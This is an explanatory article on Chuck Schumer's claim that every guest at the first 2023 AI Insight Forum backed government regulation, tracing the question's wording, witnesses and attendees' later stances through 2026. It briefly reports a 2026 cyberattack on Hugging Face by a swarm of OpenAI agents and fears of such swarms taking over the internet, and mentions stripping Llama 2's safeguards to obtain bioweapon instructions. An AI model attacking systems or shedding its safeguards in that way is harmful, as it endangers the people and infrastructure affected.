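# Chuck Schumer's Claim That Every AI Insight Forum Attendee Wanted Government Regulation

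## What Schumer asked, who answered and who witnessed it

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader, convened in autumn 2023. At the first forum, on September 13, technology executives sat with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers while more than 60 senators listened. Schumer came out at midday and told reporters that he had asked the room whether government was needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every person had raised a hand. He later used that answer as a premise, reminding a new group of guests of it early in the second forum, in October, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record of the series for the website Tech Policy Press.

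Congress had come late to AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year before the forum. According to the Washington Post's report on the forum, carried by the Press Herald, congressional committees had held at least ten AI hearings since January, but in five years lawmakers had passed no comprehensive law on data privacy, social media or competition among the large technology companies. The European Union was meanwhile close to agreeing its AI Act, and China had issued rules for generative AI in July. In June Schumer had said he was working on "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation, as Jalonick (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. He thought ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not produce it. At an event in July, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, he described forums where experts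 would talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen." He ran them with the other three members of the Senate AI working group, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

Many of the companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven AI developers agreed to them in July, and eight more joined on September 12, the day before the forum. The commitments, which Miller describes as non-binding, ranged from telling users when AI has generated content to testing systems thoroughly before release. The chief executives of three of the eight newcomers, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, attended the forum.

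The forum lasted about six hours in the Kennedy Caucus Room, in a Senate office building. Schumer moderated a three-hour morning session, and Rounds took over the questioning after an hour's break. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, Associated Press, 2023) reports that each attendee had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing before the two senators led a group discussion. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, described several rounds of these three-minute turns to the Washington Examiner (*Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*, 2023). The other senators could not ask questions during the morning session, and the organizers kept the press out, which drew complaints from members of both parties. Schumer explained that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation.

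### The question and its paraphrases

Schumer's office published a transcript of what he told reporters outside the room, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. In it, he says he asked "is government needed to play a role in regulating AI" and that, for all their differences of opinion, "every single person" put a hand up. In the clip that CNN (2023) broadcast the next morning, he begins the question with "is," switches to "does," and goes back to "is." That probably explains why some outlets printed "does government need to play a role," which means the same thing.

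Both are Schumer's retelling, but other people who were there also recalled the question. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies, remembered it as "Does the government need to get involved to regulate AI?" in an interview for Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will ‘end in tragedy’*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, recalled Schumer asking whether it was the government's role to regulate AI. Schumer, Harris and Cantwell all described a question about government regulation, so the gist is reasonably certain even if the exact wording is not.

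The question was easy to say yes to because it took for granted that somebody would regulate AI and was only about whether government had to be part of it. Someone who wanted companies to police themselves, with no public authority involved, would have had to keep a hand down, but almost anyone else could say yes. That included supporters of licensing, which would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models, and opponents of licensing who thought existing agencies should apply existing law. It also included executives content with the White House commitments, since the government had played a role in securing those.

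Schumer had also given his own answer first. His prepared text for the start of the day, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, includes the sentence "Government must play a role in requiring these safeguards." An attendee who declined to raise a hand would have been contradicting the host in front of most of the Senate and a good part of the industry. Everyone who raised a hand may have been sincere, but their doing so is weaker evidence of conviction than an answer people volunteer or give in private.

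Schumer concluded from the result that "we have to try to act," meaning Congress. This went further than his question, which mentioned only government. He argued that voluntary promises would not hold because some companies would refuse to go along and would drag the others down to the "lowest common denominator." An attendee could accept this argument and still think the agencies already had enough power.

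The press accounts changed the question further, making it weaker in some versions and stronger in others. Jalonick and O'Brien wrote that Schumer had asked whether government should have a role in the "oversight" of AI. A person might welcome oversight through government audits or reporting requirements but oppose every binding limit on what a company may build. In the Post's version, the question was whether the government should "intervene" in AI. That word suggests a departure from the present course, but it no longer specifies regulation, and could include research grants or retraining for displaced workers. The Hill reported that everyone raised their hands when asked whether the government should regulate AI. This version drops the more modest phrase about playing a role and makes government the regulator. Someone who pictured industry bodies writing the standards, with officials in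 a supporting part, could answer yes to Schumer's question and no to The Hill's version.

The strongest version of the claim was about new legislation. The headline of Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) presented the attendees' answer as agreement that legislation was needed, although the article quotes Schumer's milder question. The Washington Examiner likewise wrote that he had claimed a consensus on the need for legislation. Anyone who agreed with that would want Congress to pass a law, but no account has Schumer asking for a show of hands on that question. The Examiner did report that speakers consistently said Congress needed to pass regulations, but that describes their speeches and has to be checked against what each person said.

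Schumer's own wording, by contrast, became looser. At a news conference the following day, he described an early consensus that government should play some role in the technology's development, according to a paraphrase in News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. In October, he said on the Senate floor that everyone had agreed government "had to be involved." In that speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he went straight on to argue for about $32 billion in federal spending on AI. Because spending is a form of involvement, a chief executive who wanted research money and no rules could have endorsed the October wording.

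### Who "everyone" was

Schumer told Axios (2023) that he had personally called each of the 22 people invited. News accounts supply the names, and the consumer data trade association CDIA gathered them on a page about AI policy, *Topics and Issues*. Sorted by what they did for a living, they were:

| Group | Attendees |
|---|---|
| Heads and founders of technology companies (10) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clem Delangue (Hugging Face), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (Tesla and X), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
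| Former technology chief executives (2) | Bill Gates (Microsoft), Eric Schmidt (Google) |
| Heads of other industries' trade associations (2) | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association), Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association) |
| Union leaders (3) | Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild of America West), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) |
| Civil rights leaders (2) | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
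| Researchers and critics of the industry (3) | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) |

Twelve of the 22 were current or former technology executives. Their unanimity is the interesting part of the claim, because a union president or a civil rights lawyer would be expected to favor government involvement.

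Most published head counts are consistent with 22, the number given by The Hill and Miller. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* and the Post's report both say "more than 20," and the Associated Press says "almost two dozen." The 20 in Axios' *CEOs tell senators* looks like rounding. Two counts are higher. The podcast host Haddad (2023), in *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, introduced Wiley as one of 24 guests, and the Washington Examiner wrote of "more than two dozen" industry leaders. Companions may account for part of the excess. Harris's organization, in the notes to *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), says that his co-founder Aza Raskin was also an invited speaker, and Raskin is not among the 22. Adding him brings the total only to 23, so the Examiner's figure is probably imprecise.

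A larger ambiguity is whom Schumer meant by "everyone in the room." Literally, the phrase includes the senators, whose number he put at over 60 that day and about 70 the day after. Nobody who described the scene has said that senators raised their hands. Cantwell spoke of everyone on the panel, and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used nearly the same words about what the participants believed. The Post's report describes only the executives and advocates as raising their hands. The claim is therefore about the invited speakers and is not a poll of the Senate, part of which did not attend. Schumer blurred this distinction in his October speech, when he said that "Democrats, Republicans, liberals, conservatives, everyone in between" had known that government had to be involved.

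Some attendees may have left before Schumer asked the question, so "every single person" may describe a group slightly smaller than 22. Schumer announced the result at a press conference halfway through the day, and a story by the radio network NPR, reproduced in Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), included Cantwell's description of the hands by 2:32 p.m. He must therefore have asked the question during the morning session. Axios (2023) reported that Gates and Pichai were among those who "trickled out" of the room over the first part of the day, but no account gives the time of the question precisely enough to show whether either had left by then. Harris recalls that all the CEOs raised their hands, and he names Musk and Zuckerberg. Pichai told reporters outside that it was important for government to play a role, so it matters little in his case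 even if he missed the question.

### The witnesses

Schumer is the main witness and the one with the strongest interest in the answer. He had organized the forum to build support for legislation, and a unanimous answer was the best result he could have hoped for. His claim is more credible because he made it on camera within hours, while 22 people who could have contradicted him were still nearby, many of them with reporters waiting for a comment.

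Cantwell corroborated Schumer's account the same day. She was in his party and wanted an AI law, but she was not one of the four hosts, and she told reporters in the same conversation that she did not understand why the meeting was closed to the public. Booker's remark supports the substance of Schumer's claim but does not mention raised hands.

The best evidence comes from two attendees who described the scene firsthand. Wiley told CNN the next morning that Schumer was "completely right" and that "everyone raised their hand when he asked about regulation." She then questioned the value of the answer, asking "what does it mean to say regulation and what are we regulating for?" Her doubts make her confirmation more credible, because they gave her good reason to mention anyone who hadn't raised a hand. Harris's account to Fox Business is more specific because he named people. He also said that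 attendees had not discussed in detail how to regulate.

Wiley and Harris both favored regulation, so unanimity suited them too. The coverage contains no similar statement from a technology executive, such as "I raised my hand." Musk came closest when he spoke of an "overwhelming consensus" for regulation, which the Saudi Gazette quoted in its headline, *‘Overwhelming consensus’ on AI regulation, says Musk* (2023). An overwhelming consensus is a little less than a unanimous one, but he seems to have been describing the mood of the meeting, not counting hands.

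The Associated Press, The Hill and Roll Call all attribute the show of hands to Schumer, so their reports record his claim but don't add evidence for it. The Post reports the show of hands as fact. Its reporters had sources in the room, since they cite two people familiar with the meeting for a sharp exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg, but they do not say who told them about the hands.

No account has turned up of an attendee keeping a hand down, and no senator, including those who attacked the event, has disputed Schumer's description. This silence is evidence for his claim because people did talk to reporters about disagreements at the meeting. The Japan Times (2023), citing several people in the room, reported that disagreements had been apparent throughout the morning. An early Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) relied on a person in attendance, who asked for anonymity because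 of the forum's rules and described Krishna's opposition to the licensing approach that other companies favored. Since reporters heard about these disputes the same afternoon, they would very likely also have heard if a famous executive had refused to raise a hand. On this evidence, Schumer's statement that every hand went up is almost certainly accurate, except perhaps for anyone who had stepped out of the room.

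The Senate released no transcript or recording of the session, so outsiders can't confirm how Schumer worded the question, whether he explained what he meant by "regulating," or whether he also asked for hands against. They also can't tell whether any attendee raised a hand but added a condition aloud. For the second forum, Schumer's office posted participants' written statements online under the title *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. For the first, the public has mainly the remarks that Meta, Google and a few others prepared before Schumer asked his question and chose to release.

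## What the attendees said they wanted, and how critics responded

Attendees' prepared remarks for the first forum, and their comments to reporters as they left, are consistent with Schumer's claim that they all raised their hands in favor of government regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman had written "We need government to lead, and we look forward to partnering with you," according to Axios. Sundar Pichai wrote that Congress had an important role in AI regulation, The Hill reported. Elon Musk told reporters that AI needed a "referee."

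Mark Zuckerberg's speech shows that an attendee could support a government role in AI while committing to little. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), the text that Meta released, he agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards" and called the government "ultimately responsible" for balancing the interests involved. On safety, he mostly described what Meta was already doing, such as publishing research and testing its models for dangerous behavior, and he named no rule that he wanted Congress to pass.

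Nvidia's Jensen Huang seems to have made no public statement about what he wanted. The closest thing to a position is his company's support for the White House commitments, which Finkle announced in the post *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*.

The attendees agreed on a little more than the answer to Schumer's question. Jalonick and O'Brien reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (2023) that one person in the room described broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. Attendees also told the Post, whose report ran in the Press Herald, that there was some consensus on an international body for AI, similar to nuclear regulators. Schumer said that people had mentioned licensing, testing and other ways for the United States to regulate AI, "but no consensus emerged yet," Roll Call reported.

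### Who would regulate, and with what powers

Musk wanted a federal department of AI. According to Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises*, he imagined it working like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Other attendees preferred to rely on existing agencies and suggested a leading role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The proposals differed in regulatory power as well as organization, since the FAA can ground a plane, while NIST writes technical standards and has no general authority to make companies follow them.

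Even Musk was in no hurry for rules. He compared AI to cars in the 1960s, when manufacturers fought seat belts despite clear data that belts saved lives, and said technology companies should not end up in the same position. But he told reporters that the point of the forum was not "jumping into the deep end and making rules." As he described it to Roll Call and others, a group would first study the technology, then somebody would propose rules, industry would object, and a consensus would eventually follow.

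Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the room, had endorsed licensing, but the chief executive of another, IBM's Arvind Krishna, spoke against it at the forum. IBM wanted rules for particular risky uses of AI instead of rules for the technology itself. "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms," Krishna said in a statement reproduced in techitcom's *AI and You*, a copy of a news column. Under IBM's approach, a bank that used a model to approve loans might face strict requirements while a game studio using the same model faced none. Under licensing, the developer might need permission before supplying the model to either customer.

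In October, Krishna was also telling people in Washington that the law should hold the makers of AI accountable for it, a position that he said "doesn't probably make me very popular amongst everybody," according to *IBM CEO*, an article about his campaign. He accepted that such rules would expose IBM to some legal risk, but said the risk was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies. A bill based on his position would have relied on lawsuits after something went wrong, rather than on the advance permission that Microsoft favored.

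### Open-source models

Zuckerberg spent much of his speech defending Meta's practice of letting anyone download, run and modify its language model Llama 2 for free. He argued that American companies should set the standard the world uses, noting that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He said Meta could make its models safer by selecting the training data, looking for problems before release and working with cloud providers that add filters. He also argued that outside scrutiny makes open software more secure, and that free access helps people and businesses compete. He added that Meta's people were "not zealots" and would reconsider the practice if AI systems came close to superintelligence.

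Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology challenged the argument about safeguards. He told the room that his team had needed $800 and a few hours to remove the safety controls from Llama 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet, two people familiar with the meeting told the Post. His reply amounts to an argument that removing the safeguards does little harm, and doesn't dispute that they were removed. Whether he is right depends on how much more help the model gives than a search engine would. The accounts of the exchange don't mention either man offering evidence on that point.

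Altman took a position between them. He told reporters that open release was fine for some models, but that "some things in the future" might be different, so "we need to evaluate the models as they go." Zuckerberg also allowed that future systems might be too powerful to give away, so he and Altman were closer in principle than their companies' practices suggest. There was still a dispute over who should decide. Zuckerberg described the decision as Meta's to make, whereas Harris complained in a statement quoted by the Press Herald that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

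### Which harms come first

Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised the possibility that AI could threaten human existence. Musk told reporters there was "some chance—above zero—that AI will kill us all" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji said she had tried to counterbalance the idea that the danger lies in AI working too well for its makers to control. She wanted senators to look at systems already in use, especially at errors that most affect people who are poorly represented in the data.

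Raji gave an example from medicine. OpenAI's GPT-4 had done well on the medical school entrance exam, but she told the forum that this did not make it suitable for answering patients' questions. She said someone would have to test it in a health care setting, where IBM's Watson had failed. Raji and Musk also clashed over self-driving cars, apparently because Musk, whose company sells driver-assistance software, seemed to play down concerns about them. Engadget took that detail from a Bloomberg report that relied on a person in the room.

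Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, said working people feared that AI would "make our jobs worse, make us earn less, maybe even cost us our jobs." She accused Hollywood studio heads of threatening the livelihoods of writers and actors. The studios' chief lobbyist, Charles Rivkin, was in the room.

These priorities point toward different laws. A senator persuaded by Musk might regulate the few companies that train the most powerful models. Raji's examples would lead to testing wherever a model is used, including in hospitals that have never trained one. Shuler's complaint is partly about employers and could lead to changes in labor law. A single bill could include all three measures, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the people who raised their hands had agreed to one another's.

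### Why everyone could say yes

Schumer's question raised none of these disputes. It also mentioned no agency, duty or penalty, so saying yes committed no one to anything specific. If he had asked whether companies should need a license, Krishna and Microsoft's Satya Nadella would presumably have voted differently from each other. Harris and Zuckerberg would probably have disagreed on a question about restricting open-source models. Confino observed that the tech leaders' recommendations "largely tracked with their companies' interests," and the leaders could all say yes to a question that named no policy without going against those interests.

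At the second forum, on October 24, the attendees were again unanimous when Schumer asked who agreed that AI innovation would require significant federal funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended, told Time that every hand went up. The 21 guests included university professors, founders of AI companies and an executive of the chipmaker Micron. Many of them worked in fields that would receive such funding, and they did not have to say which other programs should be cut to pay for it.

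In his speech the next day, Schumer announced "universal agreement" on investing significant resources and a renewed consensus that government had to be involved, but said only that "just about everybody" in the room saw $32 billion as "a floor, not a ceiling." That figure came from a 2021 report by a national commission that Schmidt had chaired, and Schmidt had proposed it at the first forum, according to another attendee, Rumman Chowdhury. In its May 2024 roadmap of recommendations to Senate committees, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group claimed that "all of the attendees" had endorsed at least $8 billion for 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. The group also restated the first forum's agreement as support for an important government role in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails," which combined subsidies and regulation.

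The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attended the second forum, a week after publishing a manifesto that, in Miller's description, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. If Schumer's renewed consensus included Andreessen, it included someone who wanted hardly any rules. But the accounts describe only a vote on funding that day, so Schumer may never have asked him about regulation directly. Miller found that the greatest tension in the room was over how much regulation was reasonable.

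Venkatasubramanian nevertheless thought the first show of hands had been useful. He said that when Schumer reminded the new guests of it, it set a baseline, and the discussion could move on to "what" and "how." That is a fair defense of asking the question, since the show of hands made it harder for anyone to argue for no regulation at all. He was also pleasantly surprised that many people from business argued forcefully for regulation. Another guest, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Time that Congress needed to "actually pass some laws, now." He also said that another attendee had shut him down when he tried to discuss the race toward superintelligence.

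### Objections to the closed doors

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, skipped the first forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." He rejected the idea that hearing from "the biggest monopolists in the world" was a breakthrough and said that "the whole framework is wrong." Hawley supported regulation and had co-written a licensing proposal, but he objected to companies advising Congress on their own rules and doing so in private.

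Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended and was angry that senators had to sit and listen. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," she told reporters. She said the companies were getting "special treatment," and Miller reports that she called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected to off-the-record meetings for senators before Schumer held any of the forums. In a June 2023 letter to him, the center and Encode Justice, a youth organization, supported his effort at bipartisan legislation but said that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open." They asked him to release the briefing materials, open future meetings to the public and consider the people whom badly designed AI systems directly affect. On November 30,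 2026, after Democrats had won back the Senate, two of the center's leaders renewed the objection in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) and argued that secrecy had also hurt the legislation.

Schumer's main defense was that closed doors allowed candor, and the roadmap includes a similar argument, that they let experts challenge each other. He also argued that senators needed help with a highly technical subject, and some agreed that they had received it. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said that she "learned a lot," while Angus King, a Maine independent, joked that he would call the session "Schumer University."

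Harris's argument with Zuckerberg suggests that candor was more than an excuse for closing the forum, though Harris had made a career of criticizing technology companies in public and might have said the same at a hearing. Candor is a weaker defense when applied to the show of hands. Schumer announced the attendees' agreement to the press right away, while the person who told Jalonick and O'Brien about the dispute over licensing asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. The format therefore made it easier for the public to hear about the agreement than about its limits. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open, but he kept the public out of all nine. Publishing written statements from the second forum onward met part of the objection, because readers could see what those speakers had asked for.

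### The guest list and regulatory capture

The first reports of the guest list named no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers, and prominent AI ethicists complained. The day before the forum, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) still criticized the government for limiting who took part in the conversation. By then Schumer had invited Shuler and several other advocates and scientists, and he opened the session by calling the group "very balanced."

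Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, disagreed. She told Miller she was unhappy that the first forum "wasn't balanced," though she welcomed the greater variety at later ones. Miller put the share of attendees from high-profile technology companies at around 60 percent. The share is slightly lower on the roadmap's list, where 17 of the 31 people named worked for a technology company or had once run one. The list apparently has 31 names because it includes colleagues who accompanied the invited speakers.

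Opponents of regulation could have objected that Schumer got a unanimous answer by inviting nobody likely to say no. No named opponent seems to have said this publicly at the time, and Stoyanovich had a different worry, that independent voices would be missing when Congress wrote the law. The objection still has some force, because the 22 invited speakers included nobody from a free-market think tank. People with that outlook attended later forums, including Andreessen at the second and Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute at the fifth. Schumer could point to the labor and civil rights leaders as proof that he had not invited only industry, but their presence made a unanimous yes more likely. The guest list does less to explain why the executives raised their hands. Schumer could hardly have held a meeting of the industry's leaders without Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI,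 and those companies would have to obey whatever Congress passed.

Critics who distrust the executives' support for regulation explain it as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. IBM made this argument against licensing in a policy statement carried by IT-Online, warning that a licensing regime "risks creating a form of regulatory capture" that would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage and "cement the market power of a few players." A license might require lawyers, safety tests and months of waiting. Microsoft could easily absorb those costs, but a startup might run out of money before getting one. If officials also relied on the largest companies for technical advice, the requirements could end up close to what those companies were already doing.

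IBM also had interests at stake, since it favored open models and sold AI to other businesses. Its argument could still be right despite that self-interest, just as licensing could be a good idea despite Microsoft's size, so motive alone isn't enough to judge which company had the better policy.

The subject came up again in December at the eighth forum, which was about catastrophic risks. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Miller that attendees had discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from motives such as regulatory capture. Others said that the room had quickly rejected the regulatory capture theory. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had reason to reject it, were present, but so were academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Russell said that the people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost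 exactly those with money at stake. His observation counts against the idea that the whole industry was exaggerating the danger to win favorable rules, but it is weaker evidence about a few leading developers, whose interests differ from those of an investor with shares in many small companies.

A company may also want regulation for a more innocent reason. Todd Young, one of the forum's Republican hosts, told reporters that without rules the incentives favored whoever released models quickly, and that some companies were holding back advanced models until a regulatory system existed. A company holding back its models would want a law that bound its competitors too, even if it did not want to drive them out of business. It would have raised its hand at the first forum alongside any company that hoped for regulatory capture. If Schumer's account is right, Krishna also raised his hand, although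 his company was warning against capture.

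## What the attendees did when specific rules were proposed

Within a year of the show of hands, a California AI bill, SB 1047, divided several of the attendees. Elon Musk backed it, OpenAI and Meta objected to it, and Microsoft and Anthropic asked for large changes. The executives split again in September 2026, when Sam Altman and Musk joined a call for more government oversight of AI and Jensen Huang said there was no need for new laws.

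| Attendee | Position in 2023 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Wanted a "referee" and a federal department of AI | Supported SB 1047 in 2024; endorsed a call to slow AI development in 2026 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | "We need government to lead" | OpenAI opposed SB 1047; Altman welcomed a federal framework in 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Wanted Congress to support "innovation and safeguards"; defended open models | Meta objected to SB 1047 |
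| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | His company had endorsed licensing | Microsoft proposed substantial amendments to SB 1047 |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | No known public statement; Nvidia joined the White House commitments | Said in 2026 that "we don't need any new laws" |

All five are technology executives, so their conduct doesn't show whether the union leaders, civil rights leaders and researchers at the first forum kept to their positions.

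### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with expensive modifications of those models. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol and ensure they could shut a model down before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and file a statement that they had taken reasonable care to prevent "critical harms." These included biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and employees who reported safety problems would have been protected.

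This was milder than licensing because a developer had to declare that it had taken care but did not have to wait for an official's permission.

Wiener softened the bill further in August after hearing from the industry. He dropped a proposed state office for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and required developers to show "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance." Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had attended the first forum, had proposed substantial amendments. After the changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but that the company was not certain of this.

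OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 about a week after the amendments, saying it would hurt innovation. On the day of the first forum, Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that evaluating models was necessary, and the bill would have required the largest developers to do roughly that. OpenAI could still have had good reasons to object to this version, such as its legal standard or the fact that a single state was imposing it.

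Meta's objections were easier to predict. The bill made developers responsible for modified versions of their models as well as the originals, a particular concern for Meta because it released open models. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, argued that it would help, because safer open models would attract more developers by reducing the likelihood of harm and liability. Meta's opposition broke no promise, since Zuckerberg had defended open models at the forum and had endorsed no particular rule there.

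Musk's support carried some risk for him, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California and would have covered his own AI developer, xAI, once it trained a large enough model. He might also have benefited from a rule that slowed OpenAI, since xAI was the newer company. Even so, his support for the bill in 2024 was consistent with his call for a referee in 2023.

Some staff disagreed with their companies' positions. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting the bill. Two speakers from later forums, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, also supported it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor in support of it.

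Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He accepted that AI needed safety protocols, but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. IBM's Arvind Krishna had opposed licensing for a similar reason at the first forum.

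### OpenAI's money for child safety rules

OpenAI has also spent money to promote regulation. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed another California bill, AB 1064, which would have strengthened protections for children who use AI chatbots. Its sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot measure to enact those protections, and OpenAI responded with a competing measure. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a compromise. Several other advocacy groups objected in an open letter that the compromise would shield AI companies from liability and undermine age verification.

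Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. A political action committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, supports that effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the committee and was its only funder as of April 2026. Some of the child safety groups that the coalition approached said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew after learning about the money. The San Francisco Standard called the coalition's list of priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial," a description that also fits Schumer's question.

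OpenAI probably hadn't given up on regulation, since it pledged $10 million to a group that campaigns for it. But OpenAI got involved by proposing an alternative to someone else's rules, and critics thought the resulting compromise protected AI companies. This looks more like the regulatory capture IBM had warned about than like a broken promise.

### The calls for oversight in September 2026

In "We Must Pace the Frontier," an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also asked the federal government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. Amodei was not among the 22 people invited to the first forum, where Clark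 represented Anthropic.

One of Amodei's reasons was a July cyberattack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, and Altman had both attended the first forum.

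Altman agreed within hours and promised OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. In later posts he welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and said he was excited by ideas like independent auditors, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He did not think the company needed to wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption. He said OpenAI was already writing "explicit safety cases," or structured arguments that a system is safe, before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly.

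He wanted the government to act at home and abroad, but he presented only its work abroad as something the companies needed. "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination," he wrote. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he had also called for a compact between Washington and Beijing.

Musk replied to Amodei's essay, "Dario is right," and on a podcast two days later he called the danger of AI "very significant at this point." He didn't ask for a law in either remark, though ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) includes him among the leaders seeking greater government oversight. He had been more specific in 2023, when he named the kind of agency he wanted.

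President Donald Trump dismissed the calls on September 14. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In another post, he warned against killing "the Golden Goose." The Associated Press noted that AI spending had accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term.

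Vice President JD Vance was more measured, telling reporters that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly." But he found it weird that so many leading AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them," which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse." Critics of the first forum had voiced the same suspicion, though many of them wanted stricter rules than the companies did.

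Some commentators thought the executives had offered too little. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argued that Musk gave up nothing by saying his three words and complained that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the idea since Trump rejected it.

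Grech's point about cost is fair to Musk but less fair to Altman, who had committed OpenAI to outside evaluators and to extra work before training. The 2026 statements are also better evidence of conviction than the 2023 show of hands, because the executives spoke up without being asked, even though the president had long been hostile to new limits on AI. In 2023 they were answering their host's question. They still had something to gain in 2026, especially OpenAI, which had reason to look responsible after the attack on Hugging Face.

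### Huang and "no new laws"

On September 15, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Huang said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Amodei had argued for a slowdown earlier in the same keynote. Huang also told CBS News that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can."

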